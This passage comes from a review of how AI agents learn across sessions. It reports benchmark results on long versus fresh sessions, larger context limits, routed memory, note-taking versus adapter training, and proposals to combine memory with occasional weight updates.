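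On average, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stayed within two points of their scores in fresh sessions, and DeepSeek v4 Pro lost 5.9 points. Reliability fell more. In eight of nine combinations of model and benchmark, there were fewer tasks that the agents solved in all repeated runs. For example, GPT-5.4's average on the software issues barely changed, but the share it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

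The agents also wrote 20% to 60% fewer tokens per task. This was partly because they reused code they already knew, which was useful but sometimes spread mistakes. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and later tasks reused it without checking whether there were more. Over 1,574 runs, scripts with a fixed limit like this succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for scripts that checked they had everything. Harder tasks may partly explain the gap, because the scripts weren't randomly assigned.

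Froger and colleagues then raised the context limit from 200,000 tokens to a million, so the software agents could read far more of their history. All three models did worse. DeepSeek v4 Pro ended 15.1 points below its fresh-session score, Opus 4.6 7.1 below, and GPT-5.4 4.3 below. Li and colleagues' formula can accommodate this, because a reading budget is only an upper limit and the best method would leave some of it unused. But an operator who only increases the context limit may get worse results.

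### Can memory carry it alone?

Li and colleagues claim that an agent can learn continually without changes to the weights of its underlying model. Their best argument is that an operator can correct one record without touching the rest, which isn't possible with weights. Their formula's version for weights includes an added interference term, which stays near zero until the weights are too full and then rises as new lessons overwrite old ones.

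Work on routing supports them. Lenton's puzzles and Zhu's histories both went wrong because too much competed for a small space in the context, and a harness can reduce that competition by dividing the store. In Philip and colleagues' stream of mixed tasks, Opus 5 scored 0.178 with no memory, 0.169 with one shared history, and 0.401 with separate memories and a router. Across four models, routing also cost 65% to 72% less than the shared history.

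Agents with memory have shown little improvement on new kinds of task. Continual-ARC was a fair test of this, since all its puzzle rules come from one library of 160 basic operations, and an agent that noted these operations could have used them on rules it had never met. Neither GLM-5.3 Flash nor GPT-6 Luna saved a measurable amount on such rules. Lenton and colleagues then compared the use of notes with training for Qwen3.5-9B, using the same teacher for both. They trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, with a method called DAgger, in which Qwen attempted the puzzles and the adapter learned to imitate what GLM would have done in the situations Qwen reached.

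| What Qwen3.5-9B learned from | Saved on familiar rules | Saved on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| The teacher's notes and programs, six entries listed | 34% | −5% |
| All the teacher's files in the prompt | 64% | 2% |
| Training on the teacher's replies | 57% | 29% |

With everything in its prompt, Qwen remembered about as much as it did after training, so retrieval can't explain the gap on new rules. The remaining error seems to belong to the formula's ε∞ term, which only a different model can lower. The saving on new rules rose to 40% when Qwen trained on two users' puzzles and was 39% with four.

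Part of what Qwen learned, though, was how to operate the harness. Before training, it solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in prime-agent and 31 in a plain loop with no tools. After training it solved 47 to 52, so it also got better at the puzzles, but by less than the 29% suggests. Qwen also had a stronger model to copy, and GLM had expert guidance that Qwen did not. Lenton and colleagues tried to train Qwen without a teacher and failed, and a deployed agent often has no teacher.

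Memory can also help on new puzzles in other conditions. *ArcMemo* (2025) describes a memory of general concepts that raised a model's score on unseen ARC-AGI-1 puzzles slightly, from 55.17 to 59.33, without changing its weights. Adding concepts during the test made no difference when the model had one attempt at each puzzle. After two rounds of retries, it raised the score from 67.67 to 70.00, about the size of the variation between runs.

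Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026) argue in their position paper *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents* that agents should learn both by writing to memory and by updating their weights. The agent they propose writes new lessons to a long-term memory and uses them at once. Occasionally, once it has gathered enough experience, it replays that memory while idle and trains its weights on it. The invoice agent would keep the rule about Brandt's surcharge in its notes, where an accountant can change it. After a year, training on thousands of checked decisions might make the model better at reading any supplier's invoice.

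One paper proposing rare weight updates argues that a frozen model can't adapt when its work changes fundamentally, and that external memory forces the operator to choose between a store that grows without limit and summaries that lose details. An agent doesn't have to find or read what its weights have already absorbed. The paper predicts that rare updates, with old material replayed alongside the new, will cause much less forgetting than frequent ones. It accepts that some forgetting will remain, and it includes no experiments. The operator would also still face the practical problems of retraining.

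Both sides see a role for weight updates. Li and colleagues want lessons to move into the weights once the agent has verified them repeatedly, and back into text when new evidence contradicts them. The two sides disagree about whether an agent needs to move lessons into the weights to keep learning. Keeping each lesson in its own module might make this step safer. Li and colleagues cite WISE, which writes edits to a side memory instead of the main weights and still worked after 3,000 edits. Dorovatas and colleagues object that updates from separate modules are still hard to merge, and that low-rank updates, a common way to build such modules, can make forgetting worse.

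Froger and colleagues suggest also using training to teach a model beforehand how to work with a long history. In their method, Seq-RL, the model starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens and does six more tasks. Its reward for each task depends partly on how well the later ones go. They trained Muse Glimmer-30B on assistant tasks only and then tested it on software issues. Before this training, the model solved 45.8% of the issues in fresh sessions and 25.6% in long ones. In long sessions, it solved 24.4% after ordinary reinforcement learning on single tasks and 42.0% after Seq-RL.

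Most of that gain came from practice with long histories. A version that trained on single tasks, each placed after a saved session, reached 41.3%, though it wrote much more. Froger and colleagues tested the method on only one model. The weights stay fixed once the sessions begin, so the agent still keeps whatever it learns on the job in its conversation and files. An operator could therefore agree with Li and colleagues about where to keep new lessons and still want a model trained to use them.
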